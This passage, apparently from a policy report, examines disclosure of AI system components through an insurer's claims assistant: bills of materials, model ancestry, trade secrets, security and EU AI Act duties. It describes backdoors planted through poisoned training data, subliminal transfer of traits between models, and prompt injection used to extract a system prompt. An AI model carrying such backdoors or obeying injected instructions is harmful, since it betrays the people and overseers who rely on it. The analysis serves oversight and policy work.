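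Friedman and Leiserson regard this lack of agreement as the main obstacle to adoption. They argue that a voluntary list cannot set a minimum requirement, and that some of the G7's elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for firms to fill in consistently. Their own starting list has nine basic fields for a model and nine for a dataset. It handles ancestry better than the G7's because it has a separate field for a model's lineage and distinguishes the model's supplier from the organisation that originally made it. For the claims assistant, the supplier is the host and the original maker is the developer.

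They put a dataset's original sources, lineage, country of origin and processing history in a second group because firms often cannot establish these or describe them in a machine-readable form. For example, a web dataset with material from 90 countries has no useful country of origin.

### A list for the claims assistant

A short bill of materials for the insurer's assistant might look like this, with invented entries. The insurer could probably have left out the system prompt, since CISA allows authors to omit files that are not code.

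| Component | Version | Supplier | Built from | What the entry cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | August 2026 snapshot, hash unknown | Host; made by the developer | Base model withheld, training data withheld | Which habits it inherited from its base |
| Embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching | 2.1 | Open-source project | Base model unknown | That the policy index works only with version 2.1 |
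| Policy index | 14 September 2026 | Insurer | Insurer's policy files | That 2025 customers get the 2026 deadline |
| System prompt | Edit 31 | Insurer | Written and tested with an older snapshot | That one line makes customers claim late |
| Safety filter | Withheld | Host | Unknown | That it stops messages about injuries |
| Register tool | 4.0 | Insurer | 200 packages, in a separate list | When the model decides to use it |
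| Software that runs the model | Unknown | Host | Unknown | Whether rounding changes the answers |

The regulator could use the three entries marked "withheld" to decide what to demand from the developer and the host, and the gap between the prompt and the snapshot gives her a reason to run tests. But every fault that would hurt a customer is in the last column, and most of these faults are effects of one component on another.

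In the policy index, for example, an embedding model represents each passage as a list of numbers, and the search finds passages whose numbers resemble those of the question. Numbers from different embedding models are not comparable. If someone upgrades the embedding model to version 3.0 and forgets to rebuild the index, the search still returns passages, but they are less relevant. Every entry in the component list is accurate, but no field records that the index and the embedding model must match. An insurer could add such a field for dependencies it knew about, but not for the effect of a hidden instruction it had never seen.

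Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that a list cannot capture a system's state or behaviour at a particular moment, especially if the system calls outside tools or starts temporary agents that disappear when they finish. They still consider the list worth having because it shows what the system is built from.

### The size of the chain and its four gaps

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives a sense of how long a full list would be. It describes a reference system assembled from 48 open-source projects, with at least one for every job from collecting data to serving answers. Cesarano and Monperrus used a language model to suggest candidates and kept only those with a primary source, such as an engineering blog, showing that someone uses the project in production. They then used software to trace each project's dependencies.

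The 48 projects directly declare 4,664 packages, and the dependencies of those packages bring the total to 11,508. The projects and packages together contain about 392 million lines of code, nearly five times the 82.6 million in the projects alone. General infrastructure, such as software that packages and monitors programs, accounts for 51 million of the projects' own lines. Data collection, training and serving share this infrastructure, so an attacker who compromises one of its components can reach all three at the same time.

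Few firms would run this exact combination. The insurer, which rents its model, would install only a few of the projects and depend on the developer and host for the rest. The count also leaves out components that load only at run time, such as graphics drivers, and the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects. It covers only software packages, which are the easiest part of the chain to list. Cesarano and Monperrus describe four gaps that such a list would leave. They support this with technical argument and past incidents, and the package count indicates only the size of the problem.

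**Verifiability** matters for components as well as disclosures. An outsider can rebuild ordinary software from its source code and check that the result is identical, but training the same model twice on the same machines gives different weights, because chips schedule and round calculations differently each time. A matching hash proves that nobody altered the file, but it does not show how the developer made it.

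**Versioning** lets an operator lock a set of components that work together and restore it later. Programmers do this with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package. An insurer that tunes its prompt and filters to one model has no equivalent, because if the developer replaces the model, the insurer can restore its old prompt but not the old model.

**Observability** means that an operator can detect a change in behaviour and trace it to a component. When parts do not fit, ordinary software tends to crash, but an AI system keeps giving plausible answers. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a search-based assistant whose answers get worse after its index is rebuilt, its filter is made stricter and its prompt is edited, all within two weeks. The usual monitoring of speed and errors does not detect the problem. They propose tagging every answer with the versions of the model, prompt,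 index, filter and settings that produced it. With such a tag, the flooded customer's lawyer could have found the clerk's new policy file quickly, but only after a wrong answer.

**Traceability** means being able to list all of a component's ancestors and descendants. Its absence is the gap that bears most directly on disclosure, because developers and hosts hold the missing facts about ancestry and an overseer can't reconstruct them from outside.

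### Why a model's ancestry matters

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. Developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could automate this, because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it. If each model had come with a list of its datasets and parent models, anyone could have searched for LAION-5B to find the affected models, though distributors would still have had to remove them.

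Ancestry is harder to record for models than for ordinary software. A fine-tuned model inherits from one parent model and from the dataset used to adapt it. A distilled model inherits from the teacher model it imitates and from the dataset used to train it. A merged model combines the weights of several others and inherits from all of them. A single "base model" field would therefore miss many ancestors.

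An overseer who can test the finished model still needs to know what it was built from, because tests can miss inherited faults. Earlier research that Cesarano and Monperrus cite found that a maliciously trained model could pass standard checks and still let an attacker control it with chosen inputs. In another study, contaminating 0.01% of the training data was enough to plant such a backdoor in a type of model that learns to match images and text. When a researcher discovers a backdoor in a widely used base model, firms need to know whether their own systems were built on it.

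Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that inspecting the training data can also fail to reveal a trait the model learns from it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes 2025 work by Cloud and colleagues, who told a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then wrote something unrelated, such as continuations of the number sequence 845, 778, 982. The researchers fine-tuned a student model on those numbers, which contained no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

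The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A second team, Schrodi and colleagues, reproduced it in Google's Gemma-3-4B-it. Cloud and colleagues also reported that harmful tendencies could pass through number sequences in the same way.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student had the same base model, but did not observe it when the base models differed. Their explanation is that a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher becomes more like the teacher when it learns to copy the teacher's output, whatever that output is about.

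If this is right, an auditor could read every sequence in the student's training data and find nothing. She would learn more from the names of the student's base model and the model that wrote the data. The G7's dataset fields cover the methods used to create synthetic data, but a developer could fill them in by saying that a language model wrote the data, without naming the model. The field for a model's lineage does include models used for distillation. However, a developer who merely bought number sequences from a contractor might not think of that as distillation.

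Researchers planted the trait on purpose in these experiments, so the evidence does not show how often commercial models inherit harmful traits this way. The effect may also depend on the training method. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. If that is the cause, developers who retrain all the weights may face less risk. Outsiders cannot easily check this for GPT-4o because OpenAI does not give details of how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on models with open weights. An overseer would need to know the training method as well as the parent models, and the G7 list has an element for the method.

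### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Users spotted references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the company then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. The Decoder titled its article *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, making the same complaint about non-disclosure.

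Users could therefore reasonably complain that Cursor had not told them about the base model, but the omission was brief and Moonshot was not a victim. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor was using Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's customers could learn about both the host and the base model from this statement.

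Cursor has since been more open. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor continued training Kimi K2.5, mostly on code, then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve its performance on programming tasks. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush named the base model on the company's site. Cursor listed Kimi K2.5 among the main points when it announced the next version, Composer 2.5. It still has not disclosed the additional training data, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

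Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training. This suggests that Cursor did more than rename Kimi, but it is a poor measure of how much of Kimi's behaviour remains, because Cursor's training could leave some traits unchanged however long it lasted.

The base model's name mattered to customers who could act on it. A bank that bars models from certain countries could have refused Composer 2 or asked for an exception. A security team could have looked up published weaknesses in Kimi K2.5 and tested for them. Most programmers would probably have done nothing, and a base model's country of origin is not evidence that the product is unsafe. But Cursor could have disclosed the information in one line, naming Moonshot as the origin, Fireworks as the supplier and Kimi K2.5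 as the parent. Customers who cared found out only because other users happened to notice.

### Objections to bills of materials

Nobody needs to read a list of 11,508 packages, because scanners compare the names, versions and hashes with databases of known flaws. CISA considers the volume too great for manual checks anyway. People still have to read and interpret fields such as a model's known limitations. Scanning also doesn't help if the list is wrong. A signature can prove who issued a list and that nobody altered it, but CISA leaves the accuracy and completeness of the contents to other checks, such as tools that look for unlisted components in the finished program. A sensible arrangement would be a page for people, covering the model's supplier, maker, parent models and main datasets, and a long file for scanners.

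Publishing the long file would also help attackers. Anyone who read that the insurer still runs version 3.1 of a faulty package would know which attack to try. CISA's guidance allows firms to limit who receives a list and to withhold security-related details if they mark the omission and have a process for questions. The insurer's customers need the list much less than its security team and regulator do.

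Keeping lists secret can also leave firms unaware that they are at risk. Early in 2026, attackers published a compromised release of LiteLLM, which Cesarano and Monperrus count among the shared infrastructure of AI systems. The release stole cloud credentials and other secrets. The attackers did not need to know who used LiteLLM, because anyone who installed the release was exposed. Firms needed to know whether they used it, but one that had rented a product from another company might not have known that LiteLLM was inside.

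Small firms have a stronger complaint. A five-person contractor that builds assistants for insurers cannot make a large developer reveal its training data, so a rule requiring the contractor to supply it would penalise the wrong company. Friedman and Leiserson add that without a common minimum, each customer may want a different list, and vendors would have to present the same facts several times. Requirements that are too vague could also make firms spend heavily on collecting data that does little to reduce risk.

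As a first step, Friedman and Leiserson suggest that governments and customers require each firm to know what is in its products and answer questions about it, without having to hand over a list. The payment-card industry already requires an inventory of software components without dictating its details, and the US Congress has required government contractors to certify that they do not use hardware components from three named Chinese companies. But customers must trust the firm's answers and ask again whenever a new threat appears. Contract law and penalties for false claims help only if the requirement is clear. Friedman and Leiserson therefore want the industry to agree on a minimum list while governments set a phased timetable for adopting it.

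The burden would also be lighter if each firm had to document only the components it chose or changed, and pass on its suppliers' statements about the rest. The contractor could then list the developer's model with "base model withheld by supplier" instead of leaving the field blank, so the regulator would know to ask the developer.

Some components have no known origin, and CISA's guidance is to mark them as having unknown provenance. For example, a programmer may copy code from a project whose maintainers use pseudonyms, or a company may buy a dataset that someone else cleaned years ago without keeping notes. Even a complete entry can leave the producer's real identity unknown. In one of the worst recent attacks on open-source software, investigators traced the malicious code to a single contributor, who is still anonymous.

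An honest "unknown" is useful to an overseer, who could accept it for a tool that drafts internal emails but refuse it for one that decides insurance claims. Overseers also need to respond differently to "unknown" than to "withheld". A regulator can order a developer to reveal a base model it has withheld, but if nobody recorded where a dataset came from, the firm can only test the model more thoroughly or replace it.

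## Reasons for secrecy, and disclosure to limited audiences

Firms have four main reasons for keeping parts of an AI system secret: competitors would copy them, attackers would exploit them, users would game them, and some records contain other people's personal data. These are good reasons for withholding some layers from the public, but not all of them, and they are often weaker reasons for withholding the same material from an auditor or a judge.

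### Trade secrets

In US law, a trade secret is information that has value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken steps to protect. A developer might spend a year testing mixtures of web pages, books and code, and discard forty before finding the one that produces the best model. A competitor who reads the final mixture gets the result without running the failed experiments. If every developer had to publish its mixture, each would have a reason to wait for someone else to do the experiments. The loss is also permanent, because courts cannot make competitors forget what they have read.

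xAI made this kind of argument in December 2025, when it sued California's attorney general over AB 2013, a state law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argued that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

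On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's complaint too general. The company had conceded that many developers' datasets overlap, and it had not claimed that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. On free speech, *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes the order as finding a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but a suspension requires that a win be likely.

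xAI had also published a summary the day after it sued, and described it as revealing no trade secrets. The real dispute is therefore about how much detail the state can demand. As Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains, xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law asks for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified one specific secret it would have to publish.

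On 18 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard an appeal by xAI, now called SpaceXAI. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of the company, although one asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force. Although the appeal concerns only temporary relief, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for the company could threaten other disclosure laws.

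Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California, compares the summary to an ingredient label and points out that the law does not demand datasets, algorithms or source code. The comparison suggests that the trade-secret argument is strong against an order to publish the full dataset or the exact proportions of the mixture, because that would give away the recipe, while a list of ingredients would not.

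CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own proprietary information. The objection only partly succeeds, because a developer can put real work into choosing and combining material it does not own, and that choice may be worth protecting even if the individual documents are not.

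The case for keeping system prompts secret is weaker, and the best-known lawsuit about them ended without settling the question. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for medical professionals, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. It accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to access the tool, then extracting its system prompt through prompt injection, which means writing messages that trick a model into disobeying its instructions. OpenEvidence called the prompt an "extremely valuable asset", according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*. Pathway replied that questioning a product through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering.

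Bloomberg Law observed that if a model reveals information easily, that may show the information was not secret. OpenEvidence's trade-secrets suit against Pathway ended before a judge decided the point. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was suing in a separate case, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence then withdrew the suit in October 2025 but planned to pursue its allegations elsewhere. Hidden prompts often become public anyway.

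Some prompts take months to write, and a competitor could copy them in seconds. But the home insurer's line about waiting for a plumber's report would not help a competitor build a better assistant. It saves the insurer money only because customers do not know about it, and that is a much weaker reason for secrecy than protecting work from competitors.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the weights, since anyone who copies the file has most of the product. It is weak for the name of a base model and the numerical precision. A competitor gains little from learning that a host uses four-bit weights, and Together AI already makes this information public. Even the weights remain secret when a firm shares them with people bound to confidentiality, as it does with its own engineers and lawyers. The same can be true of sharing them with an auditor on those terms.

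### Security

The law professor Peter Swire, in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), weighs how much a disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Publishing a military plan helps the enemy a lot and one's own side very little. Publishing the code of widely used software can help defenders more than attackers, because attackers can often study the program anyway and many outsiders can help repair it.

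Swire argues that a hidden defence works best against the first attack and loses value when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. It keeps more of its value if the defender can change it between attacks.

Suppose a hidden filter on the claims assistant stops 99% of attempts to make it reveal other customers' claims. If the attempts are independent, an attacker whose software tries 300 different wordings has about a 95% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). He can then post the successful wording online. Secrecy delays him by perhaps an hour, unless the insurer notices the failed attempts and blocks his account or changes the filter.

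Secrecy is therefore more useful for filters that a firm monitors and updates than for a system prompt that stays the same for months. A prompt may still contain something that must stay hidden, such as a password for the claims register. But a firm should not put a password there, because a model can repeat anything in its prompt. A firm that has done so can remove the password and disclose the rest.

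Publication also helps defenders only if they can act on what they learn. If OpenAI published a filter rule, only OpenAI could repair it, so publication would help attackers more than anyone else. An invited security tester could report a weakness in the rule without making it public. Publishing the name of a base model helps both attackers and customers, who can look up the same published weaknesses.

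Publishing weights is a more serious step, because anyone can then retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot take the weights back. The risk depends on what the model can do. A model that can find flaws in bank software is far more useful to an attacker than a small one that sorts emails.

Secrecy can also make a system less safe. CAIDP argues that removing certain material from the training data is probably the best safeguard against people using a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done this unless the data is transparent. A public list of the removed documents would help people who want to make such weapons find useful material. The developer could instead publish the categories it removed and show the list to a regulator.

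### Gaming by users

Users can abuse a system without breaking into it. Suppose the insurer pays claims below $5,000 automatically and sends larger ones to an inspector. If it publishes the threshold, a customer with $3,000 of damage can claim $4,900, and honest customers pay for this through higher premiums.

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes the contest that follows, in which people change their behaviour to get a better result and the firm changes its system in response. The firm can change its rules often or rely on traits that people cannot change. For example, the insurer could choose which claims to inspect by neighbourhood instead of by size. Customers would find that hard to game, but the insurer would be treating honest people in poorer neighbourhoods as suspects.

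Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that gaming is possible in far fewer cases than firms claim. They ask how closely the factor a system measures is tied to what the firm wants to know, how easily people can change it, and whether the change leads to a wrong decision. The $5,000 threshold is vulnerable to gaming on all three counts, because the size of a claim is a poor sign of fraud, a customer can type any number, and the insurer then pays for damage that never happened.

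Other rules still work after they are published. If the insurer trusts claims more when customers send photographs within two days, publishing the rule will lead more customers to send early photographs, which are real evidence. If the insurer considers the age of the house, publishing that rule is safe because customers cannot make their houses newer. Publishing the claims deadline helps customers claim on time, which harms only an insurer that wants them to miss it.

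For other layers, gaming is mostly a minor problem. Users who know how the router works may pad their questions to reach the larger model, which costs the insurer money but gives them better answers. Knowing the precision of the weights doesn't help them game the system. Training data is harder to judge, because nobody can change what a developer collected last year, but someone who knows which websites the developer will visit next month could plant text there. This is a reason to delay publishing future sources, but not past ones.

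Where gaming is a real danger, the firm can often give the reason after the decision. For example, it could tell a customer that their claim went to an inspector because of its size, without revealing the threshold. Customers could eventually work out the threshold by comparing cases, so the firm needs to be willing to adjust its rules.

### Personal data and the right to an explanation

Training data and conversation logs contain details about people who never agreed to have them published. Removing their names may not protect them, because a street, a date and an unusual illness can be enough to identify someone. For these records, privacy is the strongest of the four arguments for secrecy, because the people harmed by disclosure have no part in the dispute between the firm and its overseer.

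Privacy justifies keeping few parts of a deployed AI system secret. Routing rules and numerical precision contain no personal data. A system prompt contains some only if the deployer inserts facts about the user, and the deployer can replace those with blanks before publishing the prompt. Privacy also does not justify refusing to tell a person how a firm used her own data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a refusal in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had denied a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring firm, rated her as not creditworthy. She asked the firm how it had reached that result, and it cited trade secrecy.

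The court held that EU data protection law entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not. If a firm believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The court also held that EU law did not permit an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

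This takes the decision about secrecy away from the firm that benefits from it. It also gives the person something she can use, which a copy of the algorithm might not be. But the right concerns automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it might not cover a customer who received a wrong deadline from a chatbot and whose claim a human later rejected.

### Source code under court order

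Criminal cases over DNA software show what restricted access can reveal. When a sample contains DNA from several people, a program estimates how much more likely the evidence is if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did. Juries tend to find this number persuasive, and the defendant cannot easily challenge it without seeing how the program works.

New York City's medical examiner wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to give the program's source code to the defence in the case of Kevin Johnson, on condition that the defence kept it confidential. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program dropped some data from its calculations under certain conditions. Users would not necessarily have known this, and the missing data could change the result in ways that were hard to predict. The laboratory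 defended the program.

Without the order, an outsider reading published descriptions of the method would have had no reason to look for that step. But because of the confidentiality restriction, Adams could not freely share the findings with other defendants whose cases had relied on the same program. In 2017 the judge lifted the restriction at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, and anyone could then examine the code.

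A similar dispute arose in New Jersey over TrueAllele, a commercial competitor. Its maker, Cybergenetics, argued that the code was a trade secret and that reading all 170,000 lines would take more than eight years. The company offered a tightly controlled inspection at which the defence's expert could take only handwritten notes. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), an appeals court ordered access to the code and related documents under a protective order, which bars the recipient from passing the material on.

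Courts do not always require disclosure of source code. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction that relied on TrueAllele, although the defence had never seen its source code. The judges accepted evidence that scientists generally accepted the program. This is a serious argument for withholding the code of software that many laboratories have tested, but tests can miss a rare condition that a reader of the code would notice.

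An expert would learn less from reading an AI system, because the weights, unlike the surrounding code, prompt, router and filters, do not contain steps that can be followed line by line. An order for the claims assistant would need to cover those readable layers and give the expert a working copy to query.

### Five recipients

Publication reaches people whom nobody would have thought to include in a limited disclosure. Users, not auditors, noticed that Cursor had built on Kimi. But competitors and attackers also read what a firm publishes, and the firm cannot withdraw it.

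Deployers need information for practical reasons and can agree by contract to keep it confidential. The insurer, for example, could rewrite its own prompt if it knew what the developer's hidden prompt contained. But the insurer cannot be relied on to protect its customers, because it might welcome a hidden prompt that made the assistant discourage claims.

Accredited auditors, whom an official body has approved as competent, can study sensitive material in depth and compare several firms. They usually cannot order a firm to change anything. Regulators can, but many have few AI experts, and freedom-of-information requests may expose the information vendors give them.

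Courts can order access to almost anything relevant and punish a party that leaks it, but they see one case at a time, and often late. The Forensic Statistical Tool had been in use for about five years before the order in Johnson's case.

Graded disclosure is a sensible arrangement that gives each recipient the detail it needs. The public might read a summary of the insurer's prompt, an auditor might read the full text, and a judge might read the version in use on the day of the flood. The weakness of this arrangement is that people without full access depend on those who have it.

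### Confidential certification

*AISPA* proposes a certification scheme for system prompts that is an example of graded disclosure. The scheme assumes that secrecy is partly legitimate, because a prompt can help attackers and reveal a firm's design choices. Independent auditors would therefore review prompts in confidence, against standard criteria. The public could look up whether a product was certified but could not read its prompt.

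The home insurer's prompt might well pass an audit. The auditor would see a line recommending that customers wait for a plumber's report, which looks like sensible advice. It is harmful only because the policy sets a deadline, which appears in retrieved files the auditor would not have. She would need those files and preferably a colleague who knows insurance. Even then, the insurer could add the line soon after receiving its certificate.

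A certificate also requires a yes-or-no judgment, and some instructions cannot be clearly judged either way. *AISPA*'s experts could not clearly classify 29 passages, including one that let users override the assistant's default behaviour at any time. The study labelled an instruction problematic only when its experts agreed unanimously. This protects products from a mistaken label, which is reasonable in research that names companies. A certifier using the same rule would approve an instruction that two out of three experts thought harmful.

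Auditors may also become too friendly with the firms that pay them, a problem known as capture. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Many of the auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. The study's experiment instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and subjected them to surprise rechecks. Under these rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

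The same safeguards could apply to prompts, but rechecks would have to compare the auditors' written reasons. A second inspector can measure smoke again, whereas two honest auditors may disagree about whether a sentence manipulates users. *AISPA* acknowledges that auditors may themselves need oversight, since auditing often lacks clear and enforceable standards.

Firms can also choose what they show and to whom. A developer could submit its core prompt but leave out the blocks it adds for particular features, or admit a cooperative auditor and refuse a critical one. Confidential certification would give independent researchers nothing to study, so it could lead people to believe that independent outsiders were checking prompts when only approved auditors were.

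The public would have to trust the certifier in place of the firm. People would have some grounds for that trust if the certifier published the criteria, the date and scope of each audit, and the names of products that failed. A rule that lets a second auditor, chosen by someone else, see the same material would also help. Cryptographic proofs that confirm a fact without revealing anything else may eventually reduce how much trust the public needs.

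The table applies the arguments above to the main layers, assuming that auditors and regulators must keep what they see confidential.

| Layer | Public | Deployer | Accredited auditor | Regulator or court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Summary of sources, which gives rivals little | Summary and licences, since it may face claims | Samples and searches, to check the summary | Any part on demand, to settle a dispute |
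| Base model | Name, so that customers can look up known faults | Name and version, to test for inherited faults | Also the training method, which affects what passes on | Same, even if the firm withholds it elsewhere |
| Weights | No general duty, since release is irreversible | Only if it hosts the model, since others can use an API | Tests on the developer's machines, which avoid copying | Same, with wider access if tests cannot settle the case |
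| Numerical precision | Yes, since nobody can game it | Yes, since it can change answers | Yes, to test the right version | Yes, with dates, to reconstruct an answer |
| Developer's prompt | Text without security details, since users are subject to it | Full text sent with its requests, to avoid conflicts | Full text, to check what the public version omits | Dated versions, to establish who caused a fault |
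| Deployer's prompt | Instructions that affect users' rights, since ignorance harms them | Already has it | Full text with the policy files, to see its effects | Version from the day in question, as evidence |
| Retrieved documents | The passage behind one's own answer, since other files may be private | Already has them | A sample, to find outdated files | The files as they stood that day, as evidence |
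| Router and fraud thresholds | Purpose only, since exact numbers invite gaming | Rules for its own requests, to judge quality | Full rules and past requests, to look for unfair treatment | Full rules, to order changes |
| Safety filters | Purpose, and notice when one acts, since rules help attackers | Settings it can change, to limit false alarms | Rules and test access, to find errors | Rules and change history, to investigate harm |
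| Conversation logs | One's own conversations, to contest an answer | Its own customers' logs, to handle complaints | A sample without names, to protect privacy | Records relevant to the case, under seal |

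## What current laws require to be disclosed

In December 2026, no AI law would have required anyone to show the flooded customer the clerk's file, or to show the insurance regulator the line about waiting for a plumber. The EU has the broadest AI disclosure rules, though it has postponed some of the most relevant ones. The United States has no general federal law on AI disclosure, so requirements there come from a few states and from the conditions that federal agencies set when they buy AI products.

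### High-risk systems in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a firm is a provider if it puts an AI model or system on the market under its own name, and a deployer if it uses a system in its work. The model's developer is therefore its provider. The home insurer built its own assistant on that model and offers it under its own name, so the insurer is probably both the provider and the deployer of the assistant. The information it can get from its suppliers depends on these roles.

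The Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to give deployers instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, known circumstances that could lead to harm, and how people should oversee it. They must also describe any maintenance the system needs, including software updates, and any changes the provider planned at the time of the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements).

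Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, an employer that bought a screening tool would learn how accurate it was and, "when appropriate", how well it worked for particular groups. Article 13 does not mention system prompts, filters or routing. The provider must also keep a more detailed file for the authorities. Annex IV's list of what goes in that file is the closest thing in the Act to a bill of materials. It includes the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions, the other software the system interacts with, and the versions of relevant software.

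The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission. Even then, the claims assistant will probably fall outside them, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home insurance.

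### What users must be told

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers far more products. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, images, audio and video. Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the grace period for marking content from older systems ended on 2 December 2026.

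The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 in July. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) explains that, under the guidelines, calling a chatbot an "assistant" is not enough notice, and neither is a general banner stating that a website uses AI. Providers need not give notice when the use of AI is obvious, but this exception does not cover consumer helpdesk chatbots. One notice at the start may not be enough for a product that gives financial, legal or health advice.

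The insurer must therefore tell the customer that she is writing to a machine. It does not have to tell her which model answered, what instructions the model had, or where the 30-day figure came from. Similarly, if the insurer used emotion recognition to check callers' voices for signs of stress, Article 50 would require it to tell them that the system was running, but not why it was running.

AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, must disclose slightly more. Under the guidelines, an agent that contacts someone to make a booking or negotiate a contract must reveal that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. Article 50 requires few other disclosures to ordinary people about who controls an AI system.

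### What model developers owe

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and so applies to the model under the insurer's assistant. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities if they ask;
- give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems;
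- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law; and
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the minimum contents of the file for authorities, including design choices, training data, computing power and energy use. Officials who receive the file must keep it confidential.

The insurer is entitled to the documentation for firms that build on the model. Annex XII requires this to cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, size, licence, input limits, and the type and origin of its training data. Knowing the number of parameters would hardly help the insurer run a claims assistant. Annex XII does not list the hidden prompt above the insurer's own, the developer's filters, or the model snapshot that an alias points to, so the insurer would not necessarily learn about them.

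The insurer can argue for more disclosure because Article 53 also requires documentation that gives firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A hidden instruction to keep answers short could count as a limitation for a firm that has to explain policy exclusions. But the developer can reply that its prompt is a trade secret, which the same paragraph of Article 53 protects.

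Information about numerical precision is even harder to obtain. Article 53 places duties on the model's provider, and a host that only runs another firm's weights is probably not one. Developers that release a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. An insurer that builds on a small open model may therefore receive no documentation, though it can test the weights itself.

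The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other means. The Code's *Model Documentation Form* marks who should receive each item. Firms that build on the model should receive their items from the developer without having to ask. Authorities must request theirs and give a legal basis and a purpose for each request.

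### System prompts in the Code of Practice

The Code's safety and security chapter calls for much more, but the European Commission describes it as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. These models could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping people make biological weapons or by escaping human control. A model counts as having systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission can include others.

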